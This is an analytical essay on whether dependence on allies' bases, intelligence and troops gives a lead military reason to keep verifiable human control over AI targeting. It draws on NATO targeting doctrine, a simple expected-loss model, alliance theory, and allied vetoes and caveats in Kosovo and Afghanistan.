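# Coalition interoperability as a reason to keep constraints on military AI

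## What is the claim, and how do coalitions fight together?

A military coalition is a group of states conducting an operation together, either under a standing alliance such as NATO or for a single campaign. The lead nation, most often the United States, supplies most of the force and usually the command systems. The other members bring intelligence, airfields, permission to cross their airspace, and troops. Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of the work of finding and choosing targets, and allies do not all accept the same limits on it. This raises the question of whether needing partners is, by itself, a reason for a military to keep its AI under rules those partners accept.

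Suppose an ally asks a government for permission to fly armed drones from an airfield on its territory. The government knows the type of aircraft, the declared aim of the campaign and roughly where the drones will go, but not whether a person approves each target. The ally's liaison officer says that someone does. But the targeting decisions are made at a headquarters on another continent, and the drone looks the same on the runway whether an officer has studied each target for an hour, clicks through a list drawn up by a program, or has only switched the system on. If a strike goes wrong, the host's ministers will have to explain to their parliament why they let the ally use the airfield.

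The drones here are invented, but the arrangement is common. In March 2026 the United States used Fairford, a base in England, for strikes against Iran. According to *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing from the British campaign group Drone Wars, US Central Command oversaw the whole campaign and probably coordinated the attacks from its headquarters in Florida.

The claim is that a military which needs its partners' data, bases, airspace and forces benefits from keeping its AI under shared rules and under human control that those partners can check, because they may withhold help from systems they do not trust. Casey Mahoney, a political scientist who had served in the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, made a similar argument in *Shared Responsibility*, published in The National Interest. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for the ethical and policy questions likely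 to arise when several countries use a system together. He thought allied values would help to legitimise US-led operations only if the allies could act on those values together in battle.

The opposite claim is that wanting to operate together pushes partners to drop their limits, because a force with more restrictions than its partners is harder to work with. American officials were making that complaint about ordinary restrictions long before military AI became an issue. DVIDS's *U.S. To Urge NATO Allies to Drop Use-of-Force Restrictions* (2004) reported that a senior US defence official told journalists before NATO's Istanbul summit that national limits made commanders less effective and could put some troops at unnecessary risk. Both claims can be true at once, for different partners or different kinds of help, and which one applies depends largely on how easily the lead nation can do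 without a given partner.

### What partners give one another

Intelligence is the least visible contribution, and the rest of the operation often has to wait for it. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance relies on its members for intelligence and for the "target material" that analysts build from it, which includes imagery, studies of how an enemy's air defences or fuel supply fit together, and files on single buildings. Members may also assess what a strike destroyed.

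A partner can go further and nominate a target, which means proposing that the coalition strike it, quite possibly with another country's aircraft. It can also offer the use of its territory. A base puts aircraft within reach of targets, and overflight rights spare them a detour and the refueling tankers a detour needs. Troops include infantry and pilots, but also staff officers in the headquarters, who see what passes through it. Political support, such as a vote, a public statement or a flag on the podium, is the hardest of these contributions to value.

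Partners can also withhold only some of their support. A government might share satellite images but not intercepted calls, or let transport planes land but not armed aircraft.

### The layers of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of different states' forces to operate together. NATO asks only that their equipment can share facilities, connect, and exchange data and services, so allies can still buy different aircraft. NATO counts technical, procedural, human and informational dimensions of interoperability, and lawyers add a legal one.

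The technical layer concerns whether one country's radio, radar or database can exchange data with another's. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024) describes the United States' planned command network, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The network would connect sensors from many forces through a shared cloud, and AI or simpler automation would match each target to the weapon best suited to it. A partner whose systems could not connect would not receive the shared picture of the battlefield, and its weapons would be left out of the matching.

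Procedures are the written agreements on who does what and in which order. Posey and Stenzel counted 1,149 standardisation agreements on the website of NATO's standards office, which gives some idea of the work involved.

Two forces can have a working link and agreed procedures and still interpret the data they exchange differently. This problem belongs to the informational layer of interoperability, and machine learning makes it matter more. Posey and Stenzel warn that without standardised data the software will be limited at best and badly wrong at worst. Getting the data is a separate difficulty. *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cautions that sharing data between partners' systems will not be straightforward.

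The human layer covers language, training and trust. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future forces, describes it as whether people speak a common operational language and trust each other. Posey and Stenzel think this trust comes from serving and drilling together. Nobody has drilled with an ally's software in quite the same way, and a partner may have met the officers who run a system but never seen how it ranks targets.

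Legal interoperability means managing legal differences between partners so that they can fight together while each meets its own obligations. Partners can differ even over a doctrine they share. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, staff who are unsure whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action must presume that it does not. The United States entered a reservation to this rule, on the ground that customary international law contains no such presumption. An American officer and an allied officer with the same photograph and the same doubt could therefore reach different conclusions. They can often leave the disagreement unspoken and move on to a clearer target, but a program that sorts thousands of buildings needs a rule for doubtful cases, so someone has to decide which country's rule it follows.

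### One target, from nomination to strike

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes targeting as the process of working out which effects would serve the military goal and matching capabilities to targets. This process starts well before anyone fires, and NATO divides it into six phases. A warehouse on the edge of a port town, where analysts in one member state believe the enemy stores missile parts, will serve as an example.

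The first phase takes place before anyone mentions the warehouse. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments are represented, approves the broad categories of targets commanders may attack and the level of civilian harm they may risk. It also approves the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. These rules can be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. Each government can then add national caveats, which restrict what its own forces may do within the coalition. NATO's formal definition, reproduced in the Estonian terminology database Sõnaveeb, covers any national limitation that stops NATO commanders from using those forces fully in line with the approved plan.

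The member state then nominates the warehouse. In the second phase, analysts establish where it is, what it does and why it matters, and other intelligence staff check their sources. A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether the target fits the commander's aims and complies with the law. If it does, the warehouse goes onto the joint target list. It may instead go onto the restricted list, for valid targets that carry conditions, or onto the no-strike list. Lawyers advise at this point but do not decide. Under US Air Force doctrine, military lawyers likewise review proposed targets, and the commander decides whether to strike.

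The third phase matches a weapon to the warehouse and estimates the likely harm to people nearby. NATO has no method of its own for this estimate and uses the American one by default. The technical data on a weapon usually stays with the countries that own it, and according to NATO's doctrine, the computer models may not be available to every member. So a partner's officer may already be relying on a calculation he cannot rerun, even without AI.

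In the fourth phase, a coordination board reviews the draft list and the commander approves it. Partners' liaison officers may sit on the board. Approval turns the list into an order, and each target goes to one part of the force, the warehouse to the air component. In the fifth phase, the air component's staff plan the mission and give it to two jets from a small member state.

A red card is a partner's power to refuse a particular task or target for its own forces or territory. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen 2019) studies the officers who hold it in US-led air campaigns. A central American headquarters assigns targets to jets from several nations, and each jet needs approval from its own nation's red card team before it may strike. The research project Intimacies of Remote Warfare describes a holder who works with legal and intelligence experts to decide whether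 they may strike the target, whether they want to, and whether they have the means. NATO dropped the term "Red Card Holder" from the 2021 edition of its doctrine but kept the function. A "national approval authority" in the headquarters can invoke caveats and veto its country's part in an operation, and must get clearance from home for any target beyond its delegated powers.

Suppose the small state's officer refuses because the damage estimate includes too many people in the flats next door. The state's jets won't strike the warehouse, but it stays on the target list, and the commander can assign it to another country's aircraft. This is called substitution, where the lead nation replaces what a partner withholds with its own resources or another partner's. A nation's veto therefore covers only its own participation. The one large exception is that a host nation can refuse consent to a strike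 on its own soil.

After the strike, the sixth phase measures what it achieved and whether to strike again.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which can take days or weeks. If a lorry leaves the warehouse at noon with the missile parts, the coalition turns to dynamic targeting, which is for targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The steps are similar, but there is less time for them. A planned target may go through several legal reviews, whereas legal advice in dynamic targeting can be just a quick exchange of words, as ICRC's *In good faith* (2021) notes. The red card officer also has less time, as does any minister the officer has to telephone.

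### Where a person can stand

AI can enter this path in two ways. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans, and a person gives the order. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to host, manage and partly automate its targeting work, is a decision-support system.

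With decision support, a person can intervene at almost every step that the warehouse went through. An analyst can ask where the nomination came from, a lawyer can query the damage estimate, the commander can strike the entry off the list, and someone can still call the aircraft back. Whether they do more than agree depends largely on how much time they have. Tollast and colleagues cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each target, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, seven people would be enough, and in either case the headquarters could truthfully say that a person reviews every target.

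An outsider cannot tell from the pace of strikes alone how carefully staff examined the targets. According to some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Tollast and colleagues attribute that scale to data gathered over decades, and staff may have examined many of the targets months earlier.

With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes earlier and is further removed from the attack. For example, a munition might circle over a strip of coast for an hour and attack any air-defence radar that switches on. A commander chooses the coast, the hour and the type of radar. An operator may be able to watch and call off the attack, as long as the radio link holds. But nobody approves the particular radar it hits or checks what is beside it at that moment.

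The engineering difference between the two can be small. Software that shows a target to an officer and waits for approval could send it straight to a weapon if someone removed the approval step. That might take only a change of settings on the same drone.

### Constraints and human control

A constraint is a limit on what a military AI system may do, or on what it may do without a person's approval. Engineers can build one into the software. In Posey and Stenzel's example, an alliance member's national caveats may forbid it to share certain information, so the alliance's cloud would send that data through "gates" and let the rest flow freely. They accept that this makes the force less effective. If a gate keeps data from a targeting program, the program cannot use it, even if its operator wants it to.

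Commanders impose other constraints by order. When NATO staff restrict a target, they must record exactly how the restriction applies, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Such an order works only if people obey it, and the person with the authority can cancel it. A software limit is no more permanent, because whoever maintains the code can change it, possibly leaving less of a record. Forces combine orders and software limits, for instance by loading a no-strike list into the program that proposes targets.

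Human control is a person's ability to understand, approve, stop and answer for a system's use of force. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. An operator with an abort button may not know why the system chose its target, and a commander who will answer for the strike in court may not have known about it beforehand. Under NATO doctrine, the damage estimate, an older and simpler tool, is there to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI, also from 2021, address some of the same issues.

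A partner needs a way to know that human control exists, as well as the control itself. Verifiable human control is human control for which another state can obtain evidence beyond the operator's word. Such evidence might be a log of who approved what and when, or a seat in the room where the approvals happen. The government with the airfield has only a liaison officer's assurance. For the autonomous aircraft that NATO members hope to fly together, JAPCC's *The Missing Pieces of NATO’s Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* lists "robust, quantifiable frameworks to build confidence" among the work still to do.

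## When does needing partners make constraints worth keeping?

A lead nation that drops a constraint on its AI usually gains speed, and it risks losing some of its partners' help. For that risk to be a good reason to keep the constraint, six conditions have to hold:

1. A partner contributes something valuable.
2. The partner objects to systems that run without the constraint.
3. The partner can tell whether the constraint is there.
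4. The partner will bear the cost of refusing.
5. The lead nation cannot replace what the partner withholds.
6. The loss, added up over all partners, exceeds the military gain from dropping the constraint.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A government may strongly dislike an ally's targeting software but still lend it an airfield because it can't risk a quarrel. Or it may refuse, and the ally's aircraft may fly from another base.

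Partners are unlikely to object to autonomy itself. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. They include ship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm. A government that refused to fight alongside any such weapon would have few allies left. Partners are more likely to object to a particular use, such as software that picks people as targets, or to an approval step too quick to be a real check.

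Partners also differ in how much they object to military AI. According to *Balancing ethics and efficiency*, a 2026 Monocle article, the United States and China appear more willing to put autonomy into operational use, while many European states remain cautious for legal, ethical and political reasons. Polls show a similar spread. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 52 per cent of Americans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 American troops, and he thought their governments might oppose an ally's use of such weapons from their territory. But he also cites a 2018 survey in which 25 per cent of Americans expressed trust in AI generally, compared with 13 per cent of Japanese, 40 per cent of Poles and 43 per cent of Turks.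 So some allied publics may be more relaxed about military AI than the American public is. These polls are old, and they cannot show what a government would do if an ally asked to use its bases.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. For each partner, v is the value of its contribution and s is the share of that contribution the lead nation can replace. The third quantity, q, is the chance that the partner refuses if the lead nation drops the constraint, minus the chance that it refuses if the lead nation keeps it. The military gain from dropping the constraint is g, in the same units as v. Keeping the constraint pays when

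sum over all partners of q × (1 − s) × v > g

Take three partners. One lends an airfield, one supplies intelligence and one sends a small contingent of troops.

| Partner | v | q | s | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield host | 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Intelligence supplier | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Troop contributor | 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 6.0 |

If g is 5, the lead nation should keep the constraint, because dropping it would gain 5 but lead to an expected loss of 6.0. Three quarters of that loss comes from the airfield. The troop contributor matters little, because even if dropping the constraint raised its chance of refusing from zero to certainty, the loss from that partner would be only 1.

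Now suppose the lead nation finds another airfield, so that s for the host rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The total falls to 3.3, and the lead nation does better by dropping the constraint, even though nobody's view of the system has changed. It breaks even when it can replace about 61 per cent of what the host provides.

If better means of checking double every q, and s for the host stays at 0.8, the total is 6.6 and the constraint is worth keeping again.

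Checking has this effect because q is the host's chance of refusing when the lead nation has dropped the constraint, minus its chance of refusing when the lead nation has kept it. Suppose the host would refuse 70 per cent of the time if it were sure the constraint was gone, and 10 per cent of the time if it were sure the constraint was there. With perfect evidence, q is 0.6. If the evidence is right three times out of four, the host refuses 55 per cent of the time when the constraint is gone and 25 per cent of the time when it is there, so q is 0.3, as in the table. If the evidence is right only half the time, the host refuses 40 per cent of the time in both cases, and q is zero.

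A host can distrust its ally and still have a q of zero. The lead nation here loses the airfield two times in five whether or not it keeps the constraint, so this partner gives it no reason to keep the constraint. With the host's q at zero and the other numbers as in the table, the expected loss is 1.5.

Poor evidence also hurts a lead nation that keeps its constraints, because the host turns that nation away a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. It therefore has a reason to want its partners to check whether it keeps them, while a lead nation that plans to drop its constraints would prefer that they didn't.

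*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that reporters asked the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The department answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. If the operator cannot establish this afterwards, a partner has little hope of knowing it beforehand. Asking the operator may not help either, because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out. A host could ask an ally whether a drone is an autonomous weapon and get an honest "no" because the ally uses the term differently.

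A negative q represents the opposite claim, that operating together loosens constraints. Suppose the intelligence supplier has looser rules than the lead nation and dislikes the constraint because it delays the use of the supplier's data. Dropping the constraint would make the supplier more likely to help. If its q is −0.2, the total in the table falls from 6.0 to 3.2, and the constraint is no longer worth keeping.

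The gain g is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Speed is not enough to measure it. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims for 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each strike decision, though neither the Air Force nor the Army has achieved that rate. Hitting more targets is a gain only if they are the right targets and hitting them helps to win the war. If the constraint mainly prevents mistakes, g could be negative, and the lead nation would be better off keeping the constraint even if it had no partners.

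The formula treats each partner's refusal as independent, but several partners may refuse at once. The lead nation may be counting on a second country's airfield to replace the first, and news coverage of one badly judged strike could lead both countries to refuse access.

It also leaves out the enemy. In *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, Wolford (2014) built a formal model of a coalition leader who can keep a partner's support by limiting the costs of the war, but who also wants to look determined to the other side. According to the Strauss Center's summary of the article (2014), it is widely held that allies demand limits on the scale of an operation in return for their cooperation. Wolford found that against a strong enemy, the need for a partner discourages bluffing and so makes war less likely. But a determined leader can prove it by going ahead without the partner. Losing a partner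 may therefore bring the lead nation some benefit, which should be subtracted from the value of the partner's contribution to get v. Wolford was modelling how large a war to fight, though, and limits on targeting software may be a much weaker signal to the enemy.

### When a weaker ally dares to refuse

The size of q depends partly on whether a partner that objects will act on its objection. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the classic account of this choice in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He described allies as torn between fear of abandonment, where an ally fails to honour its obligations, and fear of entrapment, where an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part. Guarding against one increases the risk of the other. A state that backs its ally firmly gives the ally more reason to stand by it, but may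 also make the ally more aggressive. Keeping its distance makes it easier for the state to stay out of its ally's quarrels, but the ally may then not help when the state has a dispute of its own.

Snyder was writing about whole wars, but the airfield host faces a narrower form of entrapment. If it lends the runway, it could share the blame for strikes it had no part in choosing, and the enemy might retaliate against it. If it refuses, it risks abandonment. The lead nation might share less intelligence next month, or send fewer troops in a later crisis that matters more to the host.

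In Snyder's account, a state restrains an ally by threatening not to use force on its behalf. A host that lets an ally use its airfield only if a human approves each target is trying to restrain that ally in a similar way. Whether it succeeds depends on which side needs the other more. Snyder separated direct dependence, a state's need for its ally's military help, from indirect dependence, its strategic interest in defending the ally whether or not the ally can help in return. In NATO, one of his examples, the European members depended heavily on American help, and the United States depended far less on theirs. But the United States had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power, so what happened to them still mattered to it.

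He called the overall relationship the balance of dependence and used it to explain French diplomacy before 1914. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. The balance favoured France in its relationship with Britain, so it extracted a firmer commitment from the British.

A weaker ally is therefore most likely to refuse when it has little need for the lead nation's protection, or when it expects that protection whatever it does. A valuable location makes both conditions more likely, because the lead nation can't easily replace it or let an enemy have it. Snyder thought the dilemma was weak in the NATO of his day because the rivalry between two superpowers fixed who was allied with whom. He considered this a major reason why the allies kept quarrelling, since they could disagree without much risk of losing the alliance.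 If he is right, doubts about American protection should make allies more compliant over AI, even if they trust American systems less.

AI can add to a partner's direct dependence on its ally. Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) finds that building advanced models is too expensive for smaller states, which have instead been able to license companies' models for military use. A government that relies on an ally's companies for targeting software also risks losing that software if it refuses the ally use of an airfield.

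Snyder's 1984 analysis left out domestic politics for simplicity and treated each state as a single rational actor. This is a serious gap here because ministers in the country hosting the airfield answer to a parliament. If most voters oppose autonomous weapons, a minister might prefer a dispute with an ally to losing an election. But a government that has kept the details of an operation quiet may feel very little pressure.

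The historical evidence on entrapment is mixed, and little of it concerns the airfield host's worry that a strong ally will draw in a weak one. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* found that scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought to defend an ally emboldened by the US commitment, but that concern for allies' interests, or for its reputation with them, contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. These findings are about weak allies drawing in a strong one. Snyder's later book, *Alliance politics*, examines episodes of bargaining from 1879 to 1914, mostly involving great powers. His theory is a good guide to which way the pressures run, but it does not give a value for q.

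### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose the host nation insists that a person study each target for at least ten minutes before a drone from its airfield may strike, while the lead nation requires only one minute.

The lead nation may adapt by adopting the ten-minute rule, either for the whole campaign or only for drones using that airfield. Either way, it accepts a stricter constraint because it needs the partner. But it has to hear about the objection in time. Mahoney complained in The National Interest that the Pentagon had no common process for collecting what its staff learned about partners' approaches to AI and using it in planning or weapons design. Without such a process, an objection might not reach the people who could act on it until the drones were already at the airfield.

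Alternatively, the host relaxes its rule and accepts one minute, perhaps calling this a clarification of its policy. The two countries can then operate together without friction, but the stricter constraint is gone. This outcome is likely if the host fears abandonment more than scandal.

Partners may also divide the tasks. The host admits tankers and transport aircraft but no armed drones, which fly from elsewhere under the one-minute rule. Each country keeps its own standard, but some carry more of the burden. Claerman (2024), in a presentation on human-rights law and NATO, warned that when some members operate under more restrictive rules than others, some states end up with more of the fighting and a greater risk of casualties. He added that mixed rules could expose senior commanders to political and legal risk. Unequal equipment can cause the same imbalance without any dispute over rules.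 Lin-Greenberg recalls that many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons during the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, so a small number of allies carried out most of it.

Finally, the partner can stay out altogether, leaving the lead nation to find a substitute or do without.

Dividing the tasks will often be the easiest of these options for both governments, because neither has to change its rules or admit to a breach. But it is a problem for the claim that coalitions preserve constraints, because the lead nation still carries out the same strikes with the same software, while the host can feel it bears little responsibility. The lead nation only has to fly from elsewhere, and if that is a small inconvenience, it has little reason to change.

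The speed of AI-enabled operations makes it harder to negotiate any of this during a campaign. Lin-Greenberg argues that faster warfare leaves allies less time for the consultation and compromise they normally rely on. If the host and the lead nation have not settled the ten-minute question beforehand, the software will keep running with its existing setting.

### Does restraint hold alliances together?

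In October 2026 Dan Summers argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that restraint gives Western alliances the legitimacy that holds them together. In his view, allies and voters support the use of force because law, democratic accountability and independent scrutiny limit it. If militaries remove human oversight to match their adversaries' speed, they may win more engagements but lose the support that made them strong.

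In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers imagines a commander responsible for many coalition deaths, hiding in a compound close to a site of great cultural importance. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and allied governments would struggle to defend images of the strike to the public at home. Summers thinks that no algorithm can resolve such a case, and that a lawful strike can still split a coalition.

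This argument seems right, but it applies only to what partners can see. Allied governments would see the ruined compound on television, but not whether an officer had considered the strike for an hour or a minute. Coalition politics therefore gives the lead nation a strong reason to avoid strikes that look terrible, and a much weaker reason to keep a slow approval process that its partners cannot observe. The second reason becomes stronger if hasty approval leads to more bad strikes and partners can trace those strikes back to it.

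There is also disagreement about what keeps allies together. Snyder argued that security interests would have led Western Europe to side with the United States even without cultural and ideological affinity. If he was right, allies would tolerate much looser oversight before they left. But a government can stay in NATO for its own protection and still refuse an airfield for one campaign, and the model depends only on refusals of this kind.

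Summers himself does not want militaries to keep today's constraints unchanged. He thinks no force can keep its present form of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI-enabled targeting. Commentators widely cite a figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours for the war with Iran, which he converts to about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes one team takes every decision in turn on the day itself. He proposes redesigning oversight and using AI to help, for instance to warn of allies' sensitivities or test each recommendation against legal and strategic criteria. He also wants systems that investigators can audit after a mistake. A partner might find such a system reassuring, or might see it as one opaque program checking another.

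The stronger objection to his argument is that interoperability gives countries a reason to match their rules, but not to choose the stricter ones. Two countries might share a program that releases a target to the aircraft once someone has approved it. One country wants two officers to approve each target, and the other wants one. The program would run smoothly under either rule if both countries accepted it, and requiring only one officer would be faster.

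The rule that coalition partners agree on will probably depend on how much each needs the others. The lead nation usually supplies the command systems, so its setting tends to be the starting point, as when NATO uses the American method for estimating civilian harm by default. A partner with an irreplaceable airfield might get the setting changed. A partner that contributes a few jets probably won't, though it can apply a two-officer rule to its own aircraft.

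Stricter countries have a reason to hold out against looser rules. Mahoney wrote in The National Interest that a coalition can uphold the laws of armed conflict only as far as its least capable members are able and willing to. If so, agreeing on the loosest rule lowers the whole coalition's standard, and every member may have to defend the results. But stricter countries still need some leverage to succeed.

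Summers wants allied governments to agree on which judgments should remain human before they fully integrate these systems. Snyder's theory supports this timing, whether or not one accepts the appeal to shared values. Before a partner has built its forces around the lead nation's software, it can refuse a setting it considers too loose and keep fighting with its existing systems. Once it relies on that software for its picture of the battlefield, refusing may leave its own pilots without one.

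## How did allies restrict each other's operations before AI?

Allies refused each other's targets, missions and tactics long before anyone used AI to pick a target. The outcomes of those disputes suggest how often partners act on an objection and how easily the lead nation replaces what they withhold. Five campaigns between 1999 and 2015 cover most of the possibilities, ranging from one in which a few governments could veto targets for a whole alliance to one in which a partner had a veto but couldn't tell when to use it.

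### Kosovo: a veto over everyone's targets

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Priest (1999), in *Bombing by Committee*, a Washington Post investigation, found that the American, British and French governments made the important choices. The campaign still had a reputation as a war run by committee, because NATO's 19 members had to decide unanimously. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study for the US Air Force, adds that the other 16 members voted on new categories of target but never reviewed individual aim points.

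The three-way veto began on the eleventh day of the campaign, when President Jacques Chirac saw the Yugoslav interior ministry in flames, realised how far the campaign had grown, and asked President Bill Clinton for a say in all crucial decisions. Clinton thought approvals were already too slow, so he proposed that each leader name in advance the strikes he wanted to be able to veto. Chirac wanted a veto over targets in Montenegro, a small Yugoslav republic that was trying to stay out of the war. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted one over every target for B-52 bombers flying from Britain. All three wanted to review strikes that might kill many people or affect large numbers of civilians.

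Blair's condition is probably the nearest precedent for a host that lends an airfield and wants a say over the drones flying from it. The French objections had more effect on the campaign. American commanders wanted to hit the Yugoslav electricity system in the first week, but France opposed this and also rejected a plan to cut transmission lines for days or weeks. The Americans then proposed using a secret weapon that scattered carbon-graphite thread over transformer yards and shorted them out for a few hours, and they explained what backup power the hospitals would have. France eventually agreed. Priest reports that the weapon cut power to 70 per cent of Yugoslavia on 3 May and that most of it was back within a day.

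In this case the lead nation adapted by using a milder weapon, more than a month later than it wanted. It couldn't avoid the objection by assigning the mission to another country's aircraft, because the veto covered everyone.

But three weeks later France accepted heavier strikes, which disabled the power system for days and disrupted water supplies. France also gave way over the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade. NATO's planners warned that an attack might kill up to 350 people, 250 of them civilians in nearby flats. French officials hesitated because the building also housed television and radio studios. They agreed, then asked for more study, then agreed again, and four cruise missiles hit the building on 21 April. "Persistence wore them down," said General Henry Shelton, the most senior American officer. The only target that France refused to the end was a bridge in Belgrade where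 volunteers were standing as human shields.

A count of refused targets misses the ones that nobody proposed. Shelton recalled that there was no point in seeking approval for the bridge. Lambeth writes that planners saw the alliance's cohesion as its most vulnerable point. They therefore weighed very carefully, or avoided altogether, any target or tactic that might damage it, including through excessive harm to civilians or the loss of NATO aircrew. He also says the approval rules left some working-level planners resigned to not getting targets approved. It is impossible to say how many strikes this prevented, but it may have had a larger effect than all the formal refusals.

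### The American channel

The United States kept some of its missions outside NATO's control. US European Command, rather than the alliance, assigned the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and the cruise missiles, and separate teams at the air operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, planned the American and NATO strikes. The Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of sorties from its allies to keep control of these systems and prevent leaks.

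The United States had some reason to worry about leaks. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, said afterwards that at least one ally had passed secret targeting information to Yugoslav officials. But allied crews shared the airspace and needed to know who else was in it. According to Lambeth, American aircraft sometimes appeared unexpectedly on the displays of NATO's radar planes.

The French veto still applied to the most sensitive targets, even when the United States used its separate channel. British and French leaders could review an American-only strike if the target had high political significance or the attack posed a significant risk to civilians. The missiles that hit the party headquarters were the kind of weapon that the American channel controlled, yet Washington worked hard to persuade Paris first. The allies had no such review for more ordinary targets. The United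 States therefore accepted limits on what it could hit while telling its partners very little about how it was using its most advanced weapons.

Lambeth distinguishes three kinds of allied objection. A government could refuse to approve a target at all, refuse to let anyone attack it from its soil, or refuse to attack it itself but accept an ally doing so. The first kind protected the target from the whole alliance. The other two only limited who could attack it or from where, so another ally could still attack if it had the aircraft and wanted to.

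### Afghanistan: limits on a country's own troops

NATO's mission in Afghanistan, the International Security Assistance Force, involved a different sort of restriction. Governments mostly left the overall plan alone and restricted their own troops through national caveats. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, cite NATO generals who put the number of known caveats at between 50 and 80. No one knew how many unwritten ones there were, and some came to light only when a contingent refused a commander's request. Officers also described "soft caveats", where a unit avoided an operation because it expected trouble in parliament at home, though no order forbade it.

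Germany's restrictions were the most notorious. Its troops stayed largely in the north, the quieter part of the country for most of the period. German teams trained and advised Afghan battalions, but when one of those battalions went south to fight, its German mentors stayed behind. Until 2009, Germany also barred its soldiers, in a remark attached to NATO's rules of engagement, from using lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire on withdrawing fighters.

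Other limits required officers to ask permission. In early 2004 Canada's contingent needed approval from Ottawa before any operation that might expose it to greater risk, and an answer could take 24 hours or more. French mentors had to telephone Paris before following their Afghan battalion out of their area. Canadian officers said that this call made the mentors arrive about a day late after a large prison break in 2008.

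Saideman and Auerswald studied why democracies in the same alliance and the same war gave their troops such different instructions. They conducted about 85 interviews with senior officers and civilians, including two commanders of the whole force, and compared Canada, France and Germany in detail. They argue that the differences depend first on who makes the decision. In a coalition government, several parties have to agree to send troops, and the reluctant ones ask for conditions. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can decide without that bargaining, so the instructions depend on the individual leader. Leaders who care most about the result of the mission impose few caveats, while those who worry most about how their troops behave impose many.

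They then graded the 16 countries that had at least 500 troops in Afghanistan, mainly on geographic restrictions and limits on offensive operations.

| Type of government | Tight | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | | Denmark |
| Presidential, single-party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

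The placements of Turkey and Australia are debatable, because Turkey's coalition ended in 2002, just before the period the study covers, and Australia had a coalition until 2007. But the pattern holds even if the two countries swap rows, since seven of the eight coalition governments still have medium or tight caveats.

The part of the theory about individuals is weaker. The two authors arrived at it through the interviews, so its good fit with Canada and France is weak evidence for it. Canada's caveats loosened in 2005 when General Rick Hillier became chief of the defence staff. He had served in the Balkans under tight restrictions and hated them. His predecessor's outlook was shaped more by Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death. In France the change came with Nicolas Sarkozy's election in 2007. The grades are also rough, because many governments classify their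 rules of engagement and the authors relied partly on press accounts and on what officials told them.

Public opinion explained much less about caveats than one might expect. Average support for the mission was 21 per cent in Poland, which had loose caveats, and 38 per cent in Germany, which had tight ones. Caveats also did not tighten in step with the war's falling popularity. This is a reason for caution about polls on autonomous weapons, because a hostile public may matter much more in a country where three parties have to agree on a deployment than in one where a single person decides.

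In *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) extended the research to more than 250 interviews and again found that coalition governments differed from presidential and single-party ones.

### What commanders did about caveats

Commanders usually worked around these restrictions. When Hillier led the whole NATO force in Afghanistan, before his promotion, even he needed Ottawa's permission to overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent. He called the Canadian battalion the "CAN'T BAT" and frequently used other countries' troops instead. The Canadian general who ran the Kabul operation at about the same time sometimes had to find replacements for Canadian troops while officials in Ottawa deliberated. This substitution left the plan much as it was. NATO had prepared for it with an operational plan broad enough for members to opt in or out of particular missions.

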